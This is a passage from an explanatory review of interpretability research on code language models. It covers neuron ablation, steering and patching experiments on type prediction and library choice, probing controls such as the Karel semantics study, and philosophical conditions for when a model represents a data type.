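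In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the other model in the study, removing 9,400 Python neurons barely changed the JavaScript score. It lowered the Python score from 76.83% to 43.90%, but removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 54.88%. The evidence for separate Python neurons is therefore weaker in this model than the total drop suggests. For Go, the score fell from 71.34% to 4.27%, compared with 57.98% when random neurons were removed.

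### Units for a library or a data type

Evidence for units specific to one library or data type is very limited. Both neuron studies looked for neurons specific to whole programming languages, which differ in almost every line. Python files that use different libraries share most of their syntax, so any neurons for NumPy would probably be harder to isolate than those for Go.

The closest candidates are features labelled on Neuronpedia. One in GPT-2 Small is labelled "mentions and references related to programming languages and frameworks, particularly Python and Django", though an older label for it mentions only programming languages and technologies. A feature in Gemma 2 9B is labelled "references to specific programming packages and libraries", which covers libraries in general. Another, labelled "references to programming libraries or packages", promotes the token `usepackage`, a command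 from the typesetting system LaTeX, and the site lists no known activations for it. None of these labels mentions a data type, and a label alone does not show that a feature affects which library a model imports.

A convincing test of whether neurons are specific to NumPy could apply the method of Yin and colleagues to Python files that do similar work with different libraries. Removing the NumPy neurons should lower the probability of NumPy calls, even under an unusual alias, and leave pandas calls mostly unchanged. There may be no single unit for a data type. The linear probes that read argument types from CodeLlama used all 4,096 numbers in an activation, so the information could be spread across many neurons, none of which is activated only by strings or only by integers.

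## Changing activations to test whether type information is used

Gorgone and Carcassi's probes could read argument types from CodeLlama's activations, but could not show whether the model uses those types to choose a function. To test this, a researcher has to change the activation during a run and see whether the model's choice changes to match.

There are three common ways to do this. Let h be the activation at one layer and one token position. Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α:

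h ← h + αv

Activation patching replaces h with an activation from a run on a different prompt:

h ← h from the other run

Ablation removes something. It can set the output of a component to zero, as in the experiments on neurons for programming languages, or it can remove one direction from the activation. For a direction d of length 1, the calculation is

h ← h − (h · d)d

Usage varies, and *Steering off Course* (2025) counts both adding and replacing as activation patching.

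Each method has its own weakness. If a prediction fails after an ablation, the prediction may have depended on the missing part, or the ablation may have damaged the model more generally. A steering vector can influence a prediction by producing activations that never occur in ordinary runs. A patch inserts an activation from one of the model's own runs, but that activation may not fit the rest of the new prompt.

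### Real programs, edited until the prediction fails

The main study of types, which Lucchetti and Guha first posted in 2024 and published in much revised form in 2025, uses steering. In the 2024 version, they took Python files from 5,382 projects and TypeScript files from The Stack, all of which passed a type checker. They hid one type annotation in a file and kept the resulting prompt if StarCoderBase, with 1 or 7 billion parameters, predicted the original type.

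They then made random semantics-preserving edits. An edit could rename a function's parameter, delete a different annotation, rename a class or other type defined in the file, or give a built-in type a new name. They edited each program until the model's prediction was wrong, and discarded the program if that never happened. In one 70-line Python file, the model correctly predicted `dict` for a parameter called `config`. After they renamed the parameter, the relevant part looked like this, in shortened form:

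```python
class KafkaAvroBackend(RepositoryBackend):
    def __init__(self, __tmp0: ____, ...) -> None:
        producer_config = get_producer_config(__tmp0)
```

The model now predicted `Repository`, a made-up type perhaps derived from the name `RepositoryBackend`. These lines only pass the parameter to another function, so the name `config` was probably one of the best clues to the parameter's type.

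Each original prompt and its edited version form a pair. With N pairs, the steering vector for layer ℓ is the average difference between their activations:

v_ℓ = (1/N) Σ [A_ℓ(original prompt) − A_ℓ(edited prompt)]

Here A_ℓ is the activation at the last token, which is always the marker that starts the middle section. The researchers added the vector at the same token in new prompts, at layers 10 to 14 of the smaller model and 19 to 23 of the larger one. Steering early layers was much less effective.

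The test prompts came from other source files, and the model got all of them wrong without steering. The table gives the percentage of predictions corrected by steering and by a random vector:

| Edits | 1B, Python | Random | 1B, TypeScript | Random | 7B, Python | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90 | 10 | 75 | 11 | 84 | 7 |
| Rename variables | 24 | 17 | 29 | 26 | 20 | 11 |
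| Remove annotations | 48 | 20 | 41 | 31 | 49 | 11 |
| Rename types and variables | 56 | 13 | 49 | 9 | 56 | 10 |
| Rename types, remove annotations | 60 | 11 | 63 | 11 | 59 | 9 |
| Rename variables, remove annotations | 39 | 18 | 30 | 22 | 41 | 10 |
| All edits | 36 | 16 | 51 | 11 | 50 | 10 |

For renamed types in Python, the smaller model's steering vector corrected 90% of predictions, and a random vector corrected 10%. For renamed variables, they corrected 24% and 17%. This 7-point gap is small, but with 773 test prompts it is unlikely to be chance. The 3-point gap for renamed variables in TypeScript, with 539 prompts, could easily be chance.

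A random vector corrects some predictions because the test includes only predictions the model originally got wrong. If the right type was a close second, almost any change to the activations might move it into first place. The test includes no correct predictions, so a random vector cannot lower the score, and the figures do not show how many correct predictions steering would break.

### What the same vector can do for every program

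Every prompt receives the same vector, whatever type is missing, and no type could occur more than 25 times in a dataset. A vector that only made `str` more likely could therefore have corrected at most 25 of the 484 Python test prompts with renamed types, or about 5%. The vector corrected 90%, so the model must combine it with information from each program about which type is missing.

Lucchetti and Guha also tested whether a vector from one language works in another. On Python prompts with renamed types, a TypeScript vector corrected 85% of predictions, almost as many as the Python vector. On the equivalent TypeScript prompts, a Python vector corrected 77%, slightly more than the 75% for TypeScript's own vector. Transfer was weaker when all the edits were combined. The TypeScript vector then corrected 27% of Python predictions, compared with 36% for the Python vector, and the Python vector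 corrected 34% of TypeScript predictions, compared with 51% for the TypeScript vector. Both languages put the annotation after the variable's name and a colon, so Java, which puts the type first, would be a harder test of whether the vector depends on syntax.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model by continuing its training on Python prompts with renamed types. After one pass through the data, it was about as accurate on the test prompts as the steered model. This is impressive for steering, since fine-tuning can adjust all of the model's parameters. But they compared the two methods only on renamed types, where steering works best, and fine-tuning might do considerably better on renamed variables.

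### Five models and a limit on precision

The 2025 version extends the study to five models, including Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, with 100 test prompts for each combination of model, language and kind of edit. Steering in the middle layers corrected 50% to 60% of TypeScript predictions when all edits were allowed, and up to 80% when the researchers only renamed types.

In almost every case, steering also did better than a prompt with two worked examples of edited programs. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because steering's score is its best result over many layers. With only 100 prompts, the best of twenty or thirty noisy results is likely to be a few points too high. But the worked examples had very little effect, so this probably doesn't change the conclusion.

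The new version also helps explain why steering often fails. A type checker may accept more than one annotation, as with `palindrome`. Across the 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering was less effective when more of the model's wrong predictions passed the type checker (a correlation of −0.687). Many of the predictions that passed were imprecise types, such as `any`, or `dict` where the programmer had written `Config`. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that steering enables type prediction without making the predicted types more precise.

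Some of the failures on renamed variables may therefore be acceptable annotations that differ from the programmer's choice. But the correlation compares whole groups of prompts, so it does not show that steering failed on the same prompts where the wrong type was acceptable. Reporting the results separately for predictions that passed the checker and those that failed would settle this.

### Is there a robust mechanism?

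Lucchetti and Guha argue that the models have learned a robust mechanism for type prediction, which fails to activate on unusual code.

There is good evidence that the model still has the information it needs after types are renamed. In one of the paper's illustrations, the missing annotation is `float` and the edit renames the class `Point` to `Type0`. The variable's name and the addition in the function body stay the same, so the edit makes the file look odd without removing much evidence about the missing type. A small change to the activations at the marker is then enough to restore the right answer.

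Renaming the variable removes a cue that the model may have relied on. The vector helped far less with renamed variables than with renamed types. If the model had inferred the type from the operations in the function body, the vector should have helped about equally in both cases. The simplest explanation is that many of the original predictions depended on the variable's name, as in the experiments with shuffled variable names. The imprecise annotations may account for some of the difference, but these results are only weak evidence that the mechanism relies on how the code uses a variable.

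Even for renamed types, the vector may not have much to do with types. Lucchetti and Guha interpret it as pushing the model towards the task of predicting a type, but it could also stand for something more general. They note that most of the models had the original files in their training data, whereas the edited versions were new. Because the vector is the average difference between the two, it might push the model towards treating code as familiar, or help it recall the original file. It might instead suppress artificial names such as `Type0`, if the model often gave these as wrong answers.

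A useful control would be a vector from pairs in which the same kinds of edits did not change the model's prediction. If this vector corrected as many failures, the effect would have more to do with unusual text than with type prediction. Another control is a vector from a different task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors for the right task and another task at equal length in two models. In Llama, the right task's vector had an effect of 0.824 and the other task's had almost none (−0.028). In the other model, the effects were 0.544 and 0.665, so the wrong task's vector worked about as well. Both vectors in that model were about 77 times as long as the typical natural change in its activations. At natural length, steering had almost no effect in either model.

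### Copying activations between matched programs

Lucchetti and Guha's vector is an average over many types, so it cannot show where a model holds the information that a particular variable is a string. Patching is better suited to this because it copies an activation from one specific program to another.

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) used patching to study programs whose names or comments contradict the code. They wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In the original, the names and comments matched the code. One altered version had a misleading word, such as "odd" where the code tests for even numbers, and the other had a small change in the code, such as `1` in place of `0`. All three versions of a function had the same number of tokens, so their token positions matched one to one.

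Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted each program's output. Their accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points when the words and the code disagreed. CodeLlama's accuracy, for example, fell from 88.9% to 44.4% on the functions with misleading words. The researchers kept only programs that caused a conflict in at least one model, so the average drop in ordinary code is probably smaller.

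They then copied single activations from one version (the source) into a run on another (the destination) and measured how far the prediction moved. Let m be the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the destination's answer. The recovery score is essentially

recovery = (m after the patch − m for the destination) / (m for the source − m for the destination)

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that the model's output favors the source's answer as strongly as it did in the source run. The highest scores, with medians around 1, came from patching the changed word in early layers and the final position in late layers. These results are almost guaranteed, because replacing the early activation of "odd" is nearly the same as replacing the word, and replacing the last activation before the output is nearly the same as replacing the answer.

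The tokens in between are more informative. In one program, the change from "even" to "odd" had a strong effect at a later token, the `0` in the test for even numbers. Tokens of this kind had the most influence around layers 10 and 11, with a median recovery of 0.52. The median is this high partly because the researchers counted only scores of at least 0.3. Still, half of the runs had at most one such token, so the information was not spread over the whole program.

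Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest using the same design to study API choices. One prompt could contain `import numpy as q` and the other `import pandas as q`, with all other tokens the same. If copying the activation at a later `q` from the pandas prompt into the numpy prompt makes `.DataFrame` more likely than `.zeros`, that activation carries information about which library the alias stands for. For types, one could copy the activation at the marker from the `palindrome` function into a function that takes a number. If `str` then becomes the top prediction, the activation carries more than a general instruction to write an annotation.

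Such a test would need controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a source prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens, and also patches the same number of randomly chosen components. For `palindrome`, the equivalent source prompt would use another function that takes a string but has different names and operations.

### Attention heads that carry written types

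A type written in one place has to reach the positions where the model needs it. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, do this work. At each position i, a head computes the attention weights for the tokens up to that point:

weights = softmax(q_i Kᵀ / √d)

The vector q_i depends on the current token, each row of K depends on one of the tokens the model has read, and d is the size of these vectors.

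In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025) looked for attention heads that connect a variable with its declared type. They generated programs in Python, Java and Go and ran them through Llama 2 7B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J 6B. A head qualified if its highest attention weight from the variable's name (such as `x`) went to the type (such as `int`) in every program in all three languages. All three models had such heads.

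The researchers then trained classifiers on the heads' activations at the variable's name. The classifiers identified the type perfectly within each language and also worked well on the other languages. This suggests that Python and Java share at least some components for carrying types, but it does not show that they share a whole circuit, the connected set of components that performs a task. The search kept only heads that met the criterion in every language, so it could not measure how much the model relies on language-specific heads. The researchers leave mapping the full circuit, including the earlier components that process each language's syntax, to future work.

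To test the heads' importance, they set the output of all of them to zero. They then applied classifiers trained on the residual stream of the intact model. These are the accuracies in percent when each classifier was tested on its own language:

| Model | Python, intact | Python, heads removed | Java, intact | Java, heads removed | Go, intact | Go, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 55 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 40 |
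| GPT-J 6B | 100 | 30 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 85 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 100 | 44 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 91 |

For Java, most of the information about types survived in every model, so these heads are not the only parts that carry it. Classifiers generally lost more accuracy when tested on a language other than the one they were trained on. In GPT-J, for example, a Java classifier's accuracy on Python fell from 100% to 25%. North and colleagues suggest that the heads carry a form of the type shared across languages, and that traces of each language's syntax remain without them. They also say that models may convert other languages into something like Python internally, but that this needs more investigation.

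The drops for Python may not mean that the type information was gone. The classifiers were trained on intact activations, and removing the heads may have shifted the activations so that the old classifiers no longer fit. Training new classifiers on the altered activations would show whether the information was still there. Removing the same number of other heads would also be a useful check, because damage anywhere in the model might lower the scores.

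The researchers changed the model but measured the effect with classifiers that read its activations, not with the model's own predictions. This is the most important limitation for judging whether the model uses type information. Showing that it uses the types these heads carry would require removing the heads and checking whether the model becomes worse at choosing a function that fits the variable. All the types were also written in the programs, so even a positive result would not show that the model can infer a type from operations.

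### Detecting a property and controlling it

Researchers can detect a property in a model's activations even when they cannot find a good way to control it. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for directions related to whether Gemma 2 2B would solve a Python problem correctly. They report that one feature detects errors reliably, with an F1 score of 0.821, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of errors detected. Steering with another feature fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. The model solved only about 30% of the problems before steering, so steering caused a net loss of roughly 1.5 correct programs per hundred problems.

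The detector is weaker than its F1 score suggests, so these results do not clearly show good detection with poor correction. If 70% of programs are wrong, a rule that always answers "wrong" also has an F1 score of about 0.82. The researchers also chose different features for detection and steering, so they did not test whether a direction that detects errors can correct them.

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, which studies the roles that variables play in a program, such as counting through a loop, accumulating a total or keeping the best value so far. When only one of two similar variables had a given role, linear probes ranked that one higher about 91% of the time. The probes also responded to edits that changed a variable's role, though less reliably.

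They then removed role-related directions from three Gemma models while the models solved programming problems. The directions came from sparse autoencoder features. In the largest model, the role disappeared from the program in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. In the two smaller models, the role disappeared in 41 of 91 cases, with 2 programs passing, and in 72 of 109 cases, with 4 passing. Adding the directions raised the rate of role changes in working programs by at most 3.7 percentage points over adding random directions, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

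Single features were worse than probes at detecting roles, so they may have been poor directions for steering. Vasson and colleagues also tried probe directions in a smaller comparison that limited the steering strength to levels that did not reduce correctness. In ten of the eleven combinations of model and role they completed, the best strength was zero, which means no steering. The models might still use the roles in a form that no single direction captures, but accurate probes did not lead to a reliable way of changing a variable's role. Steering experiments should also run the resulting programs, because without those tests, 131 successes out of 187 would have looked like precise control.

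### Steering the choice of library

Libraries are easier to steer than variable roles. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) tested CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on five choices. One was between Python and C++, and the other four were between libraries, including PyTorch or TensorFlow, Matplotlib or Seaborn, and NumPy or CuPy, which runs NumPy-style code on graphics processors.

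For each pair of libraries, the researchers used ChatGPT to write 100 prompts for one library, 100 for the other and 100 that named neither. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for the two libraries, taken over the last few tokens of each prompt. Unlike the vector for type prediction, it points towards one answer. The researchers added the vector at every token, using half of the prompts to choose the best layer and the rest to test it.

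With neutral prompts and no steering, the models usually chose NumPy and rarely CuPy, much as in the study of library preferences by Twist and colleagues. Steering shifted the choice substantially in all three models. It was most effective in CodeGemma, where it often determined the library almost completely. Steering toward common libraries was generally easier than steering toward rare ones such as CuPy and Boost, a collection of C++ libraries. The steering vectors often worked even when the prompt explicitly requested the other library.

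Rahman and colleagues did not compare these vectors with random ones. This matters less for CuPy than it did for types, because a random vector is unlikely to make the model use a library it almost never chooses. The NumPy results are weaker evidence that the vectors work, since the model usually chooses NumPy anyway. Another language model judged which library each program used, but nobody checked whether the programs worked. At high vector strengths, CodeGemma's output became repetitive or incomplete.

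Rahman and colleagues conclude that directions in activation space partly represent library preferences. But the vectors come from prompts that call for a particular library, so they may partly encode the request. Adding one could then have much the same effect as writing "use CuPy" in the prompt. This would show that the model responds to an internal signal about libraries, but not why it chooses NumPy when no library is requested. Removing the NumPy direction during neutral prompts would test this more directly. If the preference depends on that direction, the model should choose NumPy less often and still write working code.

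Another approach is to edit the model's parameters, which changes its behaviour permanently. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) investigates ten editing methods for correcting deprecated API calls. It also describes an earlier study that treated `math.sqrt` as deprecated and tried to replace it with an invented function, `math.square_root`. An invented replacement is useful because the model cannot have learned it during training. But even a successful edit may override the old association, so it does not show where the model originally stored the function's name.

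## When a pattern counts as a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses "representation" as philosophers of cognitive science do, so that saying a model represents a property explains part of its success or failure at a task. Machine learning researchers often use the word for any activation. In that looser sense a model represents everything it reads, so we learn very little from being told that it represents a data type.

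Specialists disagree about what this stronger sense requires. *What are we talking about?*, by researchers with opposing views on the question, describes uses of the word that range from a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to an offline model of the world. The philosopher Nicholas Shea also sees no strong consensus, but he finds a family of theories with a common core. In these theories, a representation is an internal state that has an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and takes part in internal processing that serves some task.

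Harding turns such ideas into three conditions that researchers can test on a language model. For activations to represent a property, they must carry information about it, the model must use that information for the task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

This short program gives the conditions something to work on:

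```python
word = "banana"
x = sorted(word)
x
```

Python's `sorted` always returns a list, so `x` is a list of six letters. The continuation `.append` would run, but `.upper` would crash because it is a string method. The program contains quotation marks and no square brackets, so a model that judged types by punctuation would mistake `x` for a string. The claim to test is that the model represents that `x` is a list.

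### Information about the type

The information condition asks how much a researcher could learn about the type from the activation at the final `x`. With Z for the type and h for the activation, the amount is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the type before seeing the activation and H(Z | h) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe's average loss on new programs is never below it (apart from sampling error). A good probe therefore guarantees a minimum amount of information. If half the variables in a test set are lists, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8.

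A model would meet the condition if a probe could pick out the lists in many programs like this one. Showing that a model fails the condition is much harder, because when a linear probe can't detect the type, another kind of probe still might.

The condition is also easy to meet, because the program text itself meets it. Anyone who knows Python can work out the type of `x` from those three lines, so the text carries the full 1 bit, as does any activation that preserves enough of the text.

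### Use of the information

To test whether a model uses the information about a type in an activation, a researcher reduces that information, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and lets the model continue. If the model was using it, its output should get worse, and Harding adds that it should get worse in an expected way. In an English example that she credits to a referee, a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after a singular subject. If removing the information about grammatical number brings both to 50%, the model was using it. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output has changed, but it still gets the grammatical number right.

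For `x`, the change should make the model confuse methods of different types. Suppose, for illustration, that before the change the model gives a total probability of 0.80 to list-only methods and 0.02 to string-only methods. After the change, the two totals should be much closer. A switch from `.append` to `.sort` would not count as this kind of confusion, since both are list methods.

It is difficult to change the type information without changing anything else. One activation carries information about many properties, such as the variable's name and whether it holds letters, and a change aimed at the type can easily disturb these. Harding suggests training probes for the other properties and checking that their predictions stay roughly the same. A random change of the same size shows how much disturbance to expect from a change that isn't aimed at the type. It also helps to include programs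 where the type makes no difference. If the model has to complete `print(x` and its output becomes incoherent, the change probably damaged something other than the type information.

The claim fails for this activation if the researcher removes the type information and the model still chooses list methods as confidently as before. But the researcher must first be sure that the information is gone. One method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear probe, deletes the directions that the probe relies on, and repeats until no new linear probe can recover the property. Harding notes that a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover it, in which case the rest of the model might too.

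### Getting the type wrong

Suppose `x` is a list, but the model continues with `.upper`. It may have represented `x` as a string, or it may have represented the type correctly and written `.upper` because that method often follows code about words. Harding's test is to change the activation so that the probes classify `x` as a list but their other outputs stay the same. If the model then writes a list method, a wrong type explains the original error. If it still writes `.upper`, the error had another cause. If the original activation carried no information about types, the model failed to represent the type rather than misrepresenting it.

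*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this third condition, partly because a representation can be mostly inaccurate and still support reliable success in a particular domain. For example, a model that treated every Python tuple as a list would still loop over tuples and read their elements correctly, because the two types behave alike in those operations. It would go wrong mainly when it tried to change a tuple in place, such as by appending or replacing an item.

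Harding ties representation to a task, so on her account a model could represent the type of `x` for writing an annotation but not for choosing a method. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. For experiments on code models, claims tied to a task still seem safer, because nobody has shown that a type the model uses in one task is available in another.

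The error test is worth running whether or not the definition of a representation requires it. A shallow habit could often produce the same correct completions, but it is much harder to explain an error that way if the error disappears when the researcher corrects only the type.

### From "list" to "x is a list"

A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "lists" would fall short of the claim even if the label were accurate. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a concept, such as *list*, from a proposition, such as *x is a list*, and both from an attitude towards the proposition, such as believing it, supposing it or wanting it to be true. All of these can involve the same concept:

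```python
if isinstance(x, list):
    y = x[0]
else:
    y = x
```

`x` is a list in the upper branch but not in the lower one. A feature for lists might be active throughout the fragment, since all of it is about lists. The feature would then indicate the topic of the code but not the type of `x` at any given line.

If a program has a list `x` and a string `word`, both concepts are relevant, and the model also has to keep track of which type belongs to which variable. Chalmers describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues (2024) on this kind of pairing in English. One probe finds the names in a text, another finds the countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country. Together they produce statements such as `LivesIn(Greg, Italy)`. A version for code could produce `HasType(x, list)`, which would be better evidence that the model represents the proposition than any single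 feature.

A probe that detects the type "list" would still leave open whether the model represents it as a fact or a goal. After `x = sorted(word)`, a model that has the type right should continue as if `x` is already a list. After the comment `# turn x into a list`, making `x` a list is a goal, and the model should write `x = list(x)`. A probe that answers "list" in both places doesn't distinguish the two cases, but we can distinguish them by the line the model writes next. Chalmers notes that probing suits belief-like states and does not obviously extend to goals.

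Chalmers proposes generalised attitudes that do not require a mind, and says that even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. In this modest sense, a model "believes" that `x` is a list if it has an internal state that correlates with `x` being a list and leads it to write code suited to a list.

### When the probe does the work

The main threat to probe evidence is that the probe may compute the type itself. Suppose the activation at `x` encodes only the recent tokens, including `sorted`. During training, a probe could learn that `sorted` goes with the label "list". It would then give the right answer even though the activation doesn't encode the type.

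It is difficult to separate what a probe has learned from what the model represents. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, cite Belinkov's (2022) review of probing, *Probing Classifiers*, for this difficulty. They use the term "syntactic record hypothesis" for the suspicion that the activations contain a record of the text and the probe learns to interpret it.

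Selectivity, which compares a probe with one trained on random labels, cannot distinguish a probe that reads a type the model has computed from one that infers the type itself from a record of the tokens. That record does not help predict random labels, so both probes would do well on the real task and badly on the control. To tell them apart, Jin and Rinard needed a control task whose labels are wrong but still follow from the program text by definite rules.

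### Changing what the programs mean

They built one with Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version has five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations. In the training text, each program came after five example grids, each shown before and after the program ran. The text left out the states in between. By the end of training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

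Jin and Rinard then had the model write programs and saved its activations after each operation. They trained probes to predict three facts about the robot at that point: which way it faces, how far it is from its starting position, and whether there is an obstacle in front of it. They combined the three accuracies into one score, the geometric mean:

score = (direction × position × obstacle)^(1/3)

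For the control, the researchers kept the programs and activations the same but changed what the operations mean. In one version, left and right turns are swapped. In the other, all five operations have a different effect, so that "move", for example, turns the robot left. The researchers ran every program again under the new rules, which sent the robot along a different path, and trained new probes to predict this path from the original activations. If the activations contain only a record of the operations, a probe should learn either set of rules equally well.

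In a further experiment, they hid the final grids and had the model process programs they supplied. These are the scores, in percent, for the robot's state after the last operation the model had read:

| Final grids | Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Linear | 64.4 | 59.9 | 54.8 |
| Visible | One hidden layer | 83.6 | 81.6 | 73.4 |
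| Visible | Two hidden layers | 85.6 | 83.9 | 82.5 |
| Hidden | Linear | 60.5 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| Hidden | One hidden layer | 79.8 | 79.5 | 64.7 |
| Hidden | Two hidden layers | 82.5 | 82.4 | 77.7 |

The original meanings score highest in every row. Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations cannot be just a record and that the model has learned something about what the operations do.

However, most of the accuracy remains when the operations change meaning. The largest probe still reaches 82.5% when all five have new effects. Some of this accuracy could come from converting the robot's original state into the new one, and some from reading a record of the operations, but the scores do not separate the two.

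The visible final grids also favour the original meanings. They show where the robot ends up under the real rules, so even a plain copy of the text contains some information about the original path and none about the altered ones. With the grids hidden, the advantage over swapped turns shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.7 points. Jin and Rinard point out that swapped turns are a very demanding comparison, because the new path is often a mirror image of the old one, and a probe that can decode one can easily decode the other.

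In the remaining version, where everything changes, the advantage is about 5 to 15 points even with the grids hidden. This comparison is also flawed, because the new rules give a probe more to keep track of, and it might do worse for that reason alone. Two of the five operations turn the robot under the original rules, and the two marker operations affect none of the three facts, whereas four of the five turn it under the new rules. However, the advantage grew during the second half of training, as the model got better at writing correct programs, while the difficulty of the rules stayed the same. A fairer set of rules would keep two turns, one move and two marker operations, but assign them to different words without producing a mirror image.

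The experiment is reasonable evidence that this model's activations contain more than a copy of the text, though how much more is uncertain. Jin and Rinard changed the labels and not the activations, so the experiment tests only what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses the robot's position to choose the next operation.

They also trained probes to predict states that the program had not yet reached, and they suggest that the results point to a notion of intent. Their best probe scored 77.3% when predicting two operations ahead, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the robot's state would not change. One operation ahead, the assumption did better, with 83.9% against the probe's 79.2%. This baseline is hard to beat because it uses the robot's true current state, which the probe has to work out, but the evidence for intent is still thin.

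### From five operations to Python

Jin and Rinard present their result as a counterexample to the claim, made by some people, that next-token prediction can only teach a model which tokens tend to occur together. Their model was trained on a small artificial language, but that is enough to refute a general claim, since one model that learns more, in any language, is a counterexample.

The Karel study gives much less reason to think that CodeLlama has learned what a list is. Its programs have no variables, types, loops or conditions. The model also had few shortcuts available, because the operations are random and there are no helpful names or comments. Real code offers many shortcuts, especially variable names, so training on it does less to make a model keep track of types. Each Karel program also came with five worked examples of its effect, which most code on GitHub lacks. But real code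 models are often much larger and have seen far more code, so they may have learned more despite the shortcuts.

The method could transfer to types. A researcher could take Python programs, invent alternative rules for what type each operation returns, and train a probe on the resulting types. The type would have to depend on several steps in a row, because if a single call determined it, swapping the return types of `sorted` and `len` would only rename the labels, and the new probe's task would be exactly as easy as the old one's. None of the type probes described so far has passed a test of this kind.

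### Where interventions mislead

Experiments that change activations test more directly whether a model uses a pattern, but they can produce both false positives and false negatives. Harding raises two possible causes as worries, without reporting experiments on either. The change may move an activation far from its normal values, so that the rest of the model behaves strangely, or the model may have a backup mechanism that makes up for what the researcher removed.

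An unnatural activation can produce a false positive. Suppose a researcher adds a long "string" vector at `x` and the model switches from `.append` to `.upper`. The vector may have changed the model's stored type, but if ordinary programs never produce such an activation, the switch may be weak evidence of how the model chooses methods in them. The distortion can grow more when more layers follow the change. The researcher can compare the altered activation with natural ones and use the shortest vector that works.

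A backup mechanism produces a false negative. Suppose two attention heads each bring the type of `x` to where the model uses it, and either is enough. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. Only removing both would reveal the dependence. This is one reason to be careful with North and colleagues' finding that most type information in Java survived when they removed the heads that carry written types.

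Harding suggests tracking the model's prediction between the change and the output. The logit lens does this by applying the model's final step, which turns a vector into token probabilities, to the vector at every layer. If the probability of `.upper` rises right after the change and falls back a few layers later, later layers have probably compensated for the change. If the probability never moves, compensation is a less likely explanation for the unchanged output.

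Copying an activation from another program avoids some of these problems, since the model produced it naturally. But to turn `x` from a list into a string this way, the researcher must assume that the model had the type right in the source program, which is part of what the experiment should establish. The two programs should also differ only in the type, and such pairs are hard to find outside simple examples.

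A successful intervention can also show less than it seems to. In experiments that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome, it did not supply the Eiffel Tower. The edit changed what the model produced after the tower's name, but did not give it a fact it could use starting from either the tower or Rome.

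Chalmers also describes a more convincing case. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on the moves of the board game Othello and used probes to find the contents of each square in its activations. When they changed an activation so that a black piece became a white one, the model's moves suited the altered board. The equivalent test for `x` would be to change "list" to "string" along the direction a probe has found, and see whether the model then writes string methods, loops over characters and annotates `x` as `str`. It would be hard to explain all these effects if the change had only made one token more likely.

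### When an association is enough

Few claims about code models need to pass all of these tests, and sometimes one only wants to predict rather than explain. Harding treats the evidence for a representation as a matter of degree, and says that how much is enough depends on what one wants to explain.

A company may want to know which packages a coding assistant will import, so that it can check them for security problems. In the study of library preferences by Twist and colleagues, every model used Requests and BeautifulSoup in all 100 of its answers to one request for a web scraper. If a model departed from this choice 3% of the time, the chance of seeing no departures in 100 answers would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the company can be fairly confident that the model departs from it less than 3% of the time for this request, without knowing anything about the model's activations. An account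 of the attention heads involved would add little to this prediction. The company should also vary the wording of the request and repeat the test after each model update.

Critics of this approach reply that the confidence covers only requests like the ones in the test, not a project that already uses a different library for web requests or a library that appeared last month. Such cases are common in code, and associations have failed on them before. Models that completed ordinary functions well went wrong when `len` and `print` were swapped, and type predictions changed when a parameter was renamed. If we knew how a model arrives at its answers, we could predict which changes matter. A researcher who knew that a type prediction depended on the parameter's name would have expected it to fail after the renaming.

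This is a strong point, but looking inside the model isn't always necessary, because renaming the parameter and running the model again reveals the same dependence. A known mechanism also doesn't guarantee anything about new code. Researchers find mechanisms on particular sets of programs, and the model may handle other programs differently, so a mechanism has to be tested on new cases just as an association does. Jin and Rinard ran such a test. All their training programs had at least six operations, so the model had never seen the result of a shorter program. Their largest probe still identified the robot's direction about 87% to 89% of the time after one to five operations, compared with 88% after six. However, the shorter programs used the same five kinds of operation, so they differed from the training programs much less than an unfamiliar library differs from familiar Python.

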